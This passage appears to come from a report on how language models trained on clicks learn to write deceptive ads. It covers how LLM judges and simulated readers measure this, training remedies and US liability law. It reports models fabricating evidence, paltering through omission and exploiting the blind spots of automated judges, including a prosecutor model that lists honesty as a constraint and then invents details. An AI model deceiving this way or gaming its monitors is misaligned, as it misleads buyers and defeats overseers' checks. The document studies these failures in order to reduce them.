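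Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. Their judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, looks for empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. They also propose a measure of indifference:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a product having a certain feature when asked directly, y is 1 if the model told the customer that the product has the feature and 0 if it said otherwise, and r is the correlation between p and y. A model that reports its beliefs has an index near 0, even if those beliefs are wrong, so the 25-litre mistake would not raise the index. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because its claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest model's do. A model that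 claims the product has the feature regardless of its beliefs scores near 1.

Liang and colleagues applied this to shopping assistants trained to satisfy customers immediately. When the assistant's information did not show whether a product had the desired feature, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the feature was absent, the assistant still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The judge only had to identify what the assistant had said about one feature, which is much easier than deciding whether a true statement misleads.

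All three approaches could catch the fabric sentence if the judge noticed that the ad leaves out the leaky seams. They couldn't reliably catch the 25-litre mistake, because the judge would compare the ad with the same faulty sheet.

### Agreement with people, and between judges

People often disagree about paltering too. For each type of bullshit, Liang and colleagues had ten people label each of 30 responses, with 1,200 participants in all. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. For paltering, alpha was only 0.11. The judge matched the majority's label for paltering 70% of the time, and its Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, was 0.39. It did much better on unverified claims, matching the majority 90% of the time with a kappa of 0.80.

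The low agreement on paltering may partly reflect the study's design. Participants saw the conversation but not the private information some assistants had, so they could not know what those assistants had left out. In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's reasoning and agreed with its verdict on paltering 92% of the time, but the researchers acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced the participants.

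The category's boundaries are also unclear. One of the paper's examples of paltering combines a misleading omission with a fabrication. A customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The trained assistant recommends a model whose filter type is unknown and doesn't mention that another has the right filter. It also calls its recommendation "a popular choice among our customers", though none of the information it has supports this.

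Despite these problems, the paltering label seems to capture something that matters to buyers. Liang and colleagues estimated how much worse customers' decisions were when a response contained each type of bullshit, holding the other types constant. After training, paltering was associated with a larger loss than unverified claims were (0.89 against 0.53 on the study's scale). This is a correlation, but it comes closer to measuring materiality than a count of false sentences does.

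DECOR's human labels were much more consistent. Two specialists in AI deception labelled 600 responses and agreed with a kappa of 0.836. Their agreement was only 0.554 for education, where it was hard to distinguish simplification from evasion. On this test, DECOR had an AUROC of 0.935, which means that a randomly chosen deceptive response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 93.5% of the time. Simply asking GPT-4o to judge each response achieved 0.899, so the elaborate rubric helped only a little. On 47 longer conversations, DECOR's AUROC was only 0.654.

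These results may not carry over to ads trained on clicks. Nearly half the responses in the main test were deceptive, and many of the prompts openly asked for deception, such as one in which a marketing manager wants to create the illusion of a steep discount on headphones. DECOR treats that aim as one of the decisive facts, which makes the deception easier for the judge to find. A model trained on clicks to write ads receives no such instruction. DECOR also missed a sales reply that truthfully described two skin products but steered a customer with sensitive skin towards the less suitable one. It scored every fact in that case 0.

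ASSERT shows how much the results depend on the choice of judge, though it does not compare the judges' labels with human ones. In the main experiment, a simulated user held 120 conversations with each chatbot. The table gives the share of conversations that each judge labeled free of deception.

| Chatbot | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 | Judged by Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
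| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 is the most honest chatbot according to the first judge and the least honest according to the third. The first two judges nearly agree on GPT-5.5's overall rate, but they flagged mostly different conversations. Of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. As judges, Claude Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions under pressure, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors.

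Small changes in the judge's instructions also affected the results. GPT-5.5's compliance rate was about 80% when the judge flagged any plausible violation and over 90% when it required unambiguous evidence. Repeating the conversations with the same settings produced rates from 82% to 87%. A company that changed its judge or its evidence standard between two audits could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of training.

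Adding criteria can also make honest texts look deceptive. If a judge wrongly flags a share α of honest texts on each of k criteria, and these errors are independent, it will wrongly fail 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ of them. With ten criteria and α at 2%, that is 18%, the same as GPT-5.5's entire failure rate in the baseline test. The failures could therefore be false alarms, and there are no human labels to check them against. But this calculation does not show that they were, because Fogliato and colleagues did not estimate α and some criteria do not apply to every conversation.

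### Can language models stand in for reasonable consumers?

One could ask a model to react to an ad as an ordinary reader would, rather than to judge it. Arbel, a law professor, proposes this as an inexpensive way to check judges' intuitions. In a lawsuit over a Pepsi commercial that jokingly offered a fighter jet for reward points, a judge decided alone that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. Arbel suggests that simulating members of the audience could have tested that conclusion.

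To see whether such simulations are realistic, Arbel repeated three published experiments on up to eight language models. Each answer came from a new session with no memory of the others, so the model could not adjust its answers to match earlier ones. In the main version, the model played a person with a specified age, education, income and political outlook.

The first experiment was about negligence. Legal textbooks emphasize whether a precaution was worth its cost, but the original human participants cared more about whether other people usually took it. The second compared two lies to a customer who was buying a product only for the reward points, one about the points and one about what the product was. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought the customer who was told that lie had consented more fully.

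| Difference | People | Models playing people |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence when 90% rather than 10% take the precaution (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Negligence when the precaution is cheap rather than expensive | +1.11 (not significant) | +4.41 |
| Importance of the lie about points compared with the lie about the product (7-point scale) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| Consent in the same comparison | +1.04 | +0.35 |

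The models got the direction of every effect right, including the surprising result on consent, but they got the sizes wrong. They roughly doubled the effect of common practice and underestimated the difference in consent by two thirds.

The third experiment is the closest to deceptive advertising. A customer discovers a $2.99 fee that a salesperson and a flyer had denied but the fine print allowed. Like the human participants, all eight models gave their highest rating to whether a court would enforce the fee, a lower one to whether the customer had consented to it, and the lowest to whether it was fair. Five of the eight gave answers closer to those of ordinary people than to those of legally trained respondents, a split that could easily be due to chance.

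Arbel concludes that the models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. This is a serious limitation for a copy test, whose result is a number. If simulated readers exaggerated an ad's effect as much as they did the effect of common practice, an ad that misled 9% of people would appear to mislead about 18%. The experiments also compared average ratings, whereas the FTC's test depends on the share of people who take a particular meaning from an ad. A simulation could match the average rating and still miss a minority who misunderstand the ad.

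Running more sessions does not solve this, because ten thousand answers from one model give a precise estimate of how that model responds but do not represent ten thousand independent people. The published studies may also have been in the models' training data, as Arbel acknowledges. Personas did not consistently help. In the negligence experiment, they brought the effect of cost closer to the human result but moved the effect of common practice further from it.

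Simulated readers are more useful for deciding what to test. Arbel imagines a regulator showing some of them only the front of a juice carton, with the words "made from natural fruit", and others the full packaging, which lists artificial flavours. If the first group concludes much more often that the juice is entirely natural, the label is worth testing in a survey of real shoppers. An advertiser could screen a thousand generated ads in the same way. It would still need to test some of the ads that passed with real people, because the simulated readers might all miss the same implication.

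### What judge errors do to a small change

Misleading ads may be rare both before and after click training, which makes the judge's mistakes especially important. Suppose a judge detects 80% of misleading ads and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and training raises the true share of misleading ads from 1.0% to 1.5%, a 50% increase.

| Out of 10,000 ads | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
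| Misleading | 100 | 150 |
| Misleading and flagged | 80 | 120 |
| Honest but flagged | 99 | 98.5 |
| Total flagged | 179 | 218.5 |

The number of flags rises by only 22%, because the false alarms barely change. Before training, more than half the flagged ads are honest. In general, if p is the true share of misleading ads, s the share of them that the judge detects and a its false-alarm rate, then

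flagged share = s · p + a · (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (flagged share − a) / (s − a)

The second formula recovers the true rates of 1.0% and 1.5% if the company knows s and a. Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 honest ads that people have labelled, while El and Zou checked their sales judge on ten examples.

The judge's error rates may also change when the ads do. Suppose training makes the ads more enthusiastic but no more misleading, and the added enthusiasm raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 1.5%. The share of flagged ads would rise from 1.79% to 2.29%, so deception would appear to have increased by 28% even though it hadn't changed. The company would therefore need to measure the judge's error rates separately on ads from before and after training.

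### Parts of a sound measurement

A company could measure the effect of click training by having the model write ads for the same products before and after the training. Each ad needs a list of its claims, including those it only implies. A language model can draft the list, and readers can reveal implications the draft missed by answering an open question about the ad's message.

An evidence file then records what supports each claim and when the company obtained that support. The file should draw on the product itself as well as its description, because only measuring the backpack shows that it holds 20 litres.

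The company should recruit people for its copy test from the ad's intended audience, including any group the platform mostly shows the ad to. For example, people who cycle to work in the rain may infer more from the sailing-jacket fabric than other shoppers do.

The right control text depends on what the company wants to measure. It needs a version of the ad without the disputed claim to measure what that ad conveys. To measure how training on clicks changed the model's ads, the company also needs ads from a copy of the model trained on randomly chosen winners. The Stanford experiment lacked this comparison.

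Finally, people with the evidence file should check a sample of the judge's verdicts without knowing which model wrote each ad. The sample should include both flagged and unflagged ads. In the example above, the judge left 9,821 ads unflagged before training, and 20 of them were misleading. A random thousand of these would contain about two misleading ads, so even a large check gives only a rough idea of how much the judge misses. The company can reserve copy tests for the ads that reach the most people and those whose implications the checkers dispute.

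## Ways to limit deception during training

A company that wants its ad-writing model to learn from clicks without learning to mislead can give the model rules or honest examples beforehand, change what earns reward, delay the reward until buyers know more, or check the model's claims against evidence. Wei and colleagues compared several remedies on their prosecutor models and found that those that didn't change the reward had little lasting effect.

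### Rules and honest examples

The prosecutor's ordinary instructions already asked it to be honest. A longer version listed the researchers' 42 persuasion strategies, prohibited the 11 misaligned ones, and banned inventing or exaggerating evidence. Before any reinforcement learning, these longer instructions reduced the number of prohibited strategies per game by 6.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

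Training on honest examples had a larger effect. The researchers set aside 200 cases, had a model argue them, and kept 614 games in which an LLM judge found no prohibited strategy. They then trained the prosecutor to imitate those games. When the examples came from the prosecutor model itself, prohibited strategies fell by 19.2% for the smaller model and 27.2% for the larger. When they came from GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%, respectively.

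Once reinforcement learning on the juror's belief began, the models quickly returned to the prohibited strategies, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the rest. One transcript suggests that the rules still had some effect on the model's reasoning, but not on its argument. In its reasoning about an assault case from 1849, the prosecutor listed "No false claims or misrepresentation" among its constraints. It then gave the court a date for a letter and claimed the letter matched estate records, though neither detail was in the evidence.

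The formula for the ideal ad writer helps explain why the benefit of a better starting model shrinks during training. Rules and examples make misleading texts rarer at the beginning, but they don't change how well those texts score. In the earlier example, when the starting model wrote a tenth as many misleading ads, 13% of its ads were still misleading after training.

Instructions to be truthful can also fail in models that have had no further training. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), language models played the seller in the house task that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. The researchers scored how far the seller misled the buyer, from 0 to 1. Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.48 under ordinary instructions and 0.33 when told to be truthful, but a large Llama model's score rose from 0.67 to 0.75 with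 the same change.

### Penalties in the reward

Wei and colleagues had more success when prohibited strategies cost the prosecutor reward. They kept the longer instructions and changed the reward to

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f − 0.3 · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₁)

The first three terms are still the change in the juror's probability of guilt and a small bonus for correct format. Each x is 1 if the judge finds the corresponding prohibited strategy anywhere in the game, and 0 otherwise. Inventing a witness now increases the reward only if it moves the juror's probability by more than 0.3.

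The table shows the results after 200 training steps.

| | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited strategies, penalty only | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Prohibited strategies, penalty after GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72.1% | −60.5% |
| Persuasive effect, penalty only | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Persuasive effect, penalty after GPT-5.4-mini's examples | +31.0% | +48.5% |

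The models still became more persuasive, but much less so than without the penalty. Under the ordinary instructions, 100 steps of training on belief alone had raised the persuasive effect by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. The examples from GPT-5.4-mini helped more here than they had alone, perhaps because they showed the model honest ways to earn the reward when dishonest ways had become less effective. Examples from the prosecutor model made little difference by the end.

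Most of the reduction came from coercive strategies, such as dictating the juror's conclusion. Distortion, which includes fabrication and misrepresentation, was harder to remove. This is a problem for advertising, where distortion is the main concern. One possible reason is that a judge can recognize coercion from the wording alone but has to compare a factual claim with the evidence. The penalty may also have contributed, because it depends on whether a strategy appears, not how often. It is 0.3 whether an argument contains one invented witness or six. A fixed penalty for each misleading ad would likewise give an ad writer no reason to stop at one false claim.

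The same Qwen model imposed the penalties, counted the prohibited strategies afterwards and played the juror, so the prosecutor may partly have learned to use these strategies in ways that the model fails to detect. But human reviewers largely agreed with the model's judgments in a sample that included games from penalized models halfway through training. The pattern also held when a different model played the juror, and in the house and nutrition tasks.

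A penalized model can still give a misleading account. In the case of the sailor's stolen clothes, the smaller model trained with penalties and GPT-5.4-mini's examples no longer invented a handwritten note or a surveillance video, but it still moved the juror from 10% to 82% in two rounds. It left out testimony that one defendant's wife had carried the bag into the front room herself, and it treated an ambiguous remark at the arrest as a sign of guilt. Neither tactic was penalized, because neither was on the list of prohibited strategies.

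The researchers also tried teaching the prosecutor to spot fabrications without penalizing it for making them. During reinforcement learning, they added practice questions about four kinds of statement: invented claims, real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, and paraphrased real evidence. The last two kinds kept the model from relying on length or style. The practice made the model almost perfect at spotting fabrications but barely changed its behavior. Models that were penalized for fabricating behaved better but showed no significant improvement at spotting fabrications. Teaching an ad writer to recognize that "fully waterproof" is false is therefore not enough, because writing it still gets more clicks.

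### What happens when the judge has a blind spot

In the invented example of click training, misleading ads made up 1% of the starting model's output, scored half a point higher than honest ones, and reached 60% after training. Suppose a judge recognizes all of them and the developers subtract 0.6 from their scores. The advantage of 0.5 becomes a disadvantage of 0.1. With β at 0.1, the misleading share after training is

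0.01 · exp(−1) / (0.01 · exp(−1) + 0.99) = 0.4%

Now suppose that half of the misleading ads contain false sentences, which the judge always catches, and the other half mislead only by implication, which it never catches. The implied claims keep their full advantage, and their share becomes

0.005 · exp(5) / (0.005 · exp(5) + 0.005 · exp(−1) + 0.99) = 43%

A larger penalty would not help with ads that the judge misses, because it would never apply to them. The result depends on how much of the original 1% is of a kind the judge misses.

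| Misleading ads of a kind the judge always misses | Misleading share after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 13% |
| Half | 43% |
| All | 60% |

The company might not notice, because with the judge that misses half, flagged ads would fall from 0.5% of output to 0.1% during training, which would look like a success.

Random mistakes do much less damage. If the judge misses each misleading ad at random half the time, the average penalty is 0.3 and the misleading share ends at about 7%. Doubling the penalty brings that share back to 0.4%. Both judges catch half of the misleading ads, so developers need to know which kinds of ad a judge misses, as well as its detection rate, to tell whether it is good enough to train against.

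The judge is most likely to miss implied claims, so penalizing false statements could just lead the model to replace "fully waterproof" with the line about sailing-jacket fabric. Before training against a judge, a company could test it on ads that mislead in different ways without stating anything false, and look for any type that it consistently passes.

### Baidu's rewards for correct and compliant ads

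Baidu has put a system of this kind into production for its search ads. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on several rewards at once. One is the predicted chance that someone who sees the ad will click and then convert. Others favour ads that are correct, relevant and varied, and a risk-control reward discourages exaggerated or misleading claims. The system also penalizes words on a blacklist of risky terms. It applies this penalty to the word itself rather than to the whole ad, which gives the model a more precise signal about what to change.

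The researchers compared RELATE with two earlier ad writers.

| Ad writer | Compliance rate | Change in conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Older production model | 73.0% | Baseline |
| Qwen3-8B trained to imitate past ads, with automatic corrections afterwards | 82.7% | +5.25% |
| RELATE | 93.98% | +9.19% |

The 9.19% is relative to the older model. Compared with the one that RELATE directly replaced, the gain is about 3.7%.

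"Compliance" here means that Baidu's automated risk-control system approved the ad. An ad could pass without anyone comparing it with the product or asking readers what they took from it. The risk-control reward draws on past violations, so RELATE may partly have learned what the screening system flags. In a separate test, people compared 300 pairs of ads, judging correctness and natural style together. They preferred RELATE's ad in 49% of pairs and the imitation model's in 9%, but this does not show how much of the preference was about correctness.

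The researchers also added the rewards one at a time, which shows more clearly how they conflict. In the next table, semantic quality combines correctness, relevance and risk control. The figures are from step 150 of training.

| Rewards in training | Predicted conversion rate | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| Plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Plus variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
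| Plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, with penalties on individual words (RELATE) | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions and cut semantic quality from 0.881 to 0.658. Rewarding conversions instead of clicks evidently did not protect quality. The quality score also covers relevance, so the drop does not show how many more ads made false claims.

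After the researchers added rewards to restore variety and semantic quality, RELATE kept less than a quarter of the gain in predicted conversions that the conversion reward had produced. Wang and colleagues attribute the slower progress to competition between the rewards, and longer training might recover some of the loss. Some of the lost conversions may also have been predictions that would never have come true. The researchers report no live test of the version without quality rewards, so the number of real conversions lost by adding them is unknown.

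One of RELATE's live ads shows how an implied claim might survive this training. The ad, shown for a search about correcting short-sightedness, was addressed to parents and had the headline "Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction". Its description said that short-sightedness in childhood need not mean a lifetime of glasses, but the specific benefit it mentioned was slower progression. Some parents could conclude that treatment would restore their child's sight. The baseline ad for the same search was arguably worse, since it recommended an unspecified method to try at home for 15 minutes a day.

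### Penalizing false beliefs

Instead of looking for prohibited statements, a penalty can depend on what the audience ends up believing. Abdulhai and colleagues call their measure belief misalignment:

misalignment = (|φ − b₁| − |φ − b₀|) / n

Here φ lists the house's true features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. b₀ and b₁ are the listener's estimated probabilities for those features before and after the conversation. The vertical bars sum the differences across all features, and n is the number of messages the speaker sent. The researchers then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1.

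Suppose a reader thinks the backpack has a 0.3 chance of being waterproof, then raises that to 0.8 after seeing the line about sailing-jacket fabric. The bag leaks, so the true value is 0 and the ad has increased the reader's error by 0.5. The measure flags the ad as deceptive even though its only sentence is true, and nobody had to predict the wording.

Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures. The researchers then used the belief misalignment measure to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as the seller in the house task. Task reward in the table reflects how well the seller achieved its goal.

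| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's standard instruction-following version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama before instruction training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained against deception with reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced misalignment by 77.6% compared with the standard version, or by 74% compared with the starting model. Task reward fell by about a quarter, which a real seller would notice, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe the loss in task performance as not significant. Training the model to imitate filtered conversations roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss in task performance. Given what happened to the prosecutor, though, that improvement might fade if a company later trained the model on clicks.

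An advertiser would need to change the formula before using it, because honesty about small things can cancel out deception about a large one. Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.5 about each of four features of a bag. An ad correctly informs the reader about the sleeve, the zips and the colour, which removes 1.5 of error, and falsely convinces the reader that the bag is waterproof, which adds 0.5. The total error falls by 1, so the ad counts as an improvement under the formula. Counting only the beliefs that got worse, and giving more weight to those that matter to buyers, would bring the measure closer to the legal test.

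The formula also ignores false beliefs that the listener already held. If readers assume that any hiking backpack keeps out light rain and the advertised one does not, an ad that omits this fact scores 0, although the FTC could treat it as deceptive. Finally, the listener in these experiments was a language model that tended to trust the seller. If a simulated reader misses an implication, the resulting deception can go undetected, just as it can when a judge misses one.

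### Ratings after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected ratings later to try to remove the advantage that early feedback gives false claims. They also proposed the Bullshit Index, and they studied shopping assistants in both papers.

A customer might want a television with 8K resolution but have to ask the assistant about the features of three televisions, which only the assistant can see. In ordinary training, the customer chooses a television and immediately rates the assistant. A false claim about the resolution raises the customer's expectations and therefore the rating. In what the researchers call hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what happens after the purchase, and the customer rates the assistant only after learning whether the television has 8K resolution.

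Because the outcome depends on the product, the assistant's description can no longer improve the rating by making a bad product sound good, though it can still do so by leading the customer to a better choice. According to the researchers' analysis, this holds even when the simulation makes mistakes, as long as those mistakes do not depend on what the assistant told the customer.

Researchers trained one Llama model on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, using simulated customers for both, and then tested the models on 200 people. In the table, a decision is worth −1 if the person bought a product that lacked the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid if they bought a suitable product.

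| Result with real people | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for a company that trains on clicks. People were equally happy with both assistants when they made their decision, so the company could not have told from early ratings that one assistant was leading them to buy the wrong products. The test was fairly simple, with ten scenarios, prepared answers and requirements assigned by the researchers, but the differences in the other rows are large.

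For some products, returns and complaints come late or never. Instead of waiting for them, a company can run a simulation and tell the simulated customer immediately that a bag leaks or that trials found no benefit from a heart supplement.

The simulation can do this only if the product information is right. If the sheet lists 25 litres for a 20-litre bag, the simulated customer will be satisfied with a bag that would disappoint a real one. The simulation also has to consider the right outcome, because a customer who learns only that a bag met their requirement may give a good rating to an ad that wrongly put them off a cheaper one. A rating also combines everything the customer cares about, so an excellent product could earn a high score despite a false claim about a minor feature.

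### Tracing each claim to evidence

A substantiation check requires every objective claim in a generated ad to be supported by evidence on file. For example, the model can call a bag "fully waterproof" only if the file contains a suitable test of the finished bag. Otherwise, the system removes the claim or sends the ad to a person for review. Developers can also use the result of the check as a reward during training.

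The Chinese retailer JD.com has tested a simple way to limit deception, described in *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The model that writes the ads receives a list of selling points from the seller and an instruction to use only words from that list. The researchers also removed training examples in which the real ad went beyond the selling points, so that the model would not learn to do the same. Reviewers checked ads for 500 products for accuracy and fluency and accepted 98.2% of the texts. Qwen3, a general model without this training, reached 99.6% with the same inputs, so a clear list and a strict instruction may account for most of this result when the model isn't rewarded for clicks. However, the process doesn't require the seller to have proof of the selling points.

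A reward can enforce the rule more firmly, but its exact definition matters. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the system retrieves documents related to a text, and a language model checks whether the text contradicts them. The text earns 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. This would catch an ad that calls a leaky bag waterproof if the file mentions the leaks. It would miss the silicone watch case from the Stanford experiment, because the product description did not mention the material. An advertising version should therefore also give 0 when the file contains nothing about what the ad claims. *EvidenceRL* (2026) moves in this direction by rewarding each claim's consistency with the supplied evidence, since a model can get an overall answer right while relying on unsupported reasoning.

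When training scores a model by the proportion of false claims, the model can lower its measured error rate by adding true statements of little value. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes this problem. For example, an ad for a bag that makes four claims, one of them false, has an error rate of 25%. Adding six true claims about obvious features, such as the zip and handle, lowers the rate to 10% without removing the false claim. To prevent this, the developers grouped similar claims and weighted each group by its importance to the response. An all-or-nothing score also prevents it, but penalizes an ad with one small error as much as an ad with five serious ones.

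Independent tests of accuracy training have been discouraging. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt five published methods and compared them on the same Llama model, using biographies, general instructions and short factual questions. Only two results, both on long answers, were significantly better than those of the model without the extra training. One reward gave credit for any claim that evidence supported, relevant or not, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims. Some of the rebuilt versions had much less training than the originals, so the comparison does not prove that the methods cannot work. Checking an ad should also be easier than checking a biography, because the evidence is a short product file rather than the whole web.

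Even a check that works perfectly on its own terms would let some deceptive ads through.

| Text in the ad | Evidence on file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Fully waterproof" | No test of the bag | The check correctly rejects it |
| "Holds 25 litres" | A product sheet with a typing error | The check passes a false claim |
| "Made from the fabric used in waterproof sailing jackets" | A certificate from the fabric supplier | The check passes a true claim that misleads |
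| "Finally found a bag I can trust!" | Nothing, because this looks like an opinion | The check passes an opinion that no customer held |

Better records would fix the 25-litre claim, and a ban on invented customers would fix the last line. The line about the fabric needs a different check because the problem is an implied claim. A company could ask simulated readers what they conclude about the bag from the ad, then look for evidence to support both their answers and the ad's own sentences. If several readers answered that the bag keeps things dry in the rain, the system would search the file for a test of the whole bag, find only the fabric certificate, and reject the ad.

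An ad-writing model trained against simulated readers would gradually favour the misleading implications they miss. The company can limit this by keeping some checks out of training, such as copy tests with real people. These tests are too slow and expensive to use as a reward, but because the model never trains on them, it has had no chance to learn their weaknesses. When a copy test finds a misleading implication that the automated judge passed, the company can add that type of ad to the judge's test set and find out what else the judge has been missing.

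## Who answers for a misleading generated ad

A backpack company types "20-litre backpack, padded laptop sleeve, $45" into a platform's ad tool, which generates "Fully waterproof, so your laptop stays dry in any storm." The company's advertising agency approves the line without checking it. The platform built its tool on another company's language model. When buyers' laptops get wet, US law treats the four companies behind the ad differently.

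Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act. Buyers usually sue under state consumer protection laws, and competitors under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false advertising.

### The advertiser and its agency

The law is most settled on the advertiser's liability. Because the FTC does not have to prove intent, the advertiser cannot escape liability by showing that someone else chose the words. In *FTC v. Stefanchik* (2009), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held the seller of a money-making course responsible for false promises made by the telemarketing firm it had hired.

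The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has taken a similar view of AI agents, which are programs that act on a company's behalf. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he compared an agent to any other tool, saying that people do not ask how to hold a tool responsible when it does what someone told it to do. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* also reports that Ferguson objects to describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as a way for companies to avoid liability. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summarizes his remarks similarly.

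Ferguson made these comments as chairman at an event. They are not a rule or a ruling, and a rule seems unlikely soon. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that early in 2026 the FTC's consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, said the agency had "no appetite for anything AI-related" in new rulemaking. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorized a task and within what limits. For a generated ad, the log could include the product facts the model received, the text it wrote and who approved it.

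The tool comparison doesn't fit the backpack case perfectly, because the advertiser supplied accurate facts and nobody told the tool to mention water. This doesn't change the advertiser's liability, but it matters more for the other companies.

An advertising agency is liable if it took part in preparing the ad and knew, or should have known, that a claim was deceptive. Under the FTC's guide for advertisers, an agency must check the evidence itself and may not simply accept the client's assurance. An agency that approved "fully waterproof" when the product facts did not mention water would struggle to show that it had checked the evidence. An agency that only bought the advertising space would have a better defence.

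### Does Section 230 protect the platform?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This rule usually protects the platform that shows the ad if the backpack company wrote "fully waterproof" itself. But the Act counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it, and a platform whose tool wrote the claim appears to fit that description.

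The platform could reply that its tool is neutral and that the advertiser chose the text. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a service loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In the backpack ad, the claim about water is what makes the content unlawful, and the tool wrote that claim. The platform would have a better argument if the advertiser had typed "keeps your laptop dry in any storm" and the tool had only shortened it.

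Training on clicks may also weaken the platform's claim to be neutral, because its choice of reward influences what the ads say, even if it never intended any ad to be false.

No appeals court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers ad text that a platform's own model wrote. The closest ruling is *Forrest v. Meta* (2024). The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over scam ads that used his image, and a federal judge in California declined to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the parties disagreed about whether Meta's ad tools were neutral or had contributed to the ads' content. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230's protection does not extend to text an AI system generates, but the Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

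Even without this protection, the platform would be liable only if someone showed that it broke the law. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit considered a company that managed a network of marketers, some of whom promoted weight-loss products through fake news sites. The court held the company liable because the company knew about the deception and either took part directly or had the authority to control it. A platform that writes an ad takes part directly, but it may not know that the ad is misleading.

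The FTC could instead treat the platform like an advertising agency, with a duty to check the claims in its ads. Nobody has tested this approach on a tool that writes millions of ads for products the platform never sees. The FTC's case would be stronger if there had been many complaints, or if the platform's own tests had shown that the tool invents product features.

The next table applies these rules to four ways the false claim could have entered the ad.

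| Source of "fully waterproof" | Advertiser | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser typed it | Liable (settled) | Usually protected by Section 230 (settled) |
| The tool added it and the advertiser approved it | Liable (settled) | Protection doubtful, liability untested |
| The tool published it before the advertiser's review | Probably liable, because it authorized the tool | Protection weaker still, liability untested |
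| The platform switched the tool on without being asked | Could argue that it never authorized the text (untested) | The strongest case against a platform, but untested |

A contract can change who ultimately pays. Meta planned, then paused, terms that would have made advertisers "solely responsible" for its AI edits. Such terms might stop an advertiser from recovering its losses from Meta, but they would not bind the FTC or a buyer who never agreed to them.

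### Rytr and the makers of writing tools

The developer of the underlying model is further from the ad, but the FTC can still pursue it under a theory called "means and instrumentalities", which makes a company liable for giving others the means to deceive the public. The FTC's best-known attempt to apply this theory to a text generator was its case against Rytr, but the agency later reversed itself.

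Rytr sells subscriptions to an AI writing service that could generate customer reviews and testimonials, among other texts. In September 2024, the FTC acted against Rytr and four other companies in a sweep called "Operation AI Comply", according to the law firm Reed Smith. The FTC mainly alleged that the tool could generate reviews unrelated to what users had typed or experienced, as Gordon (2026) explains in *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action*. It charged Rytr with providing the means to deceive and with an unfair practice. Rytr settled and accepted an order banning it from offering any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating reviews or testimonials.

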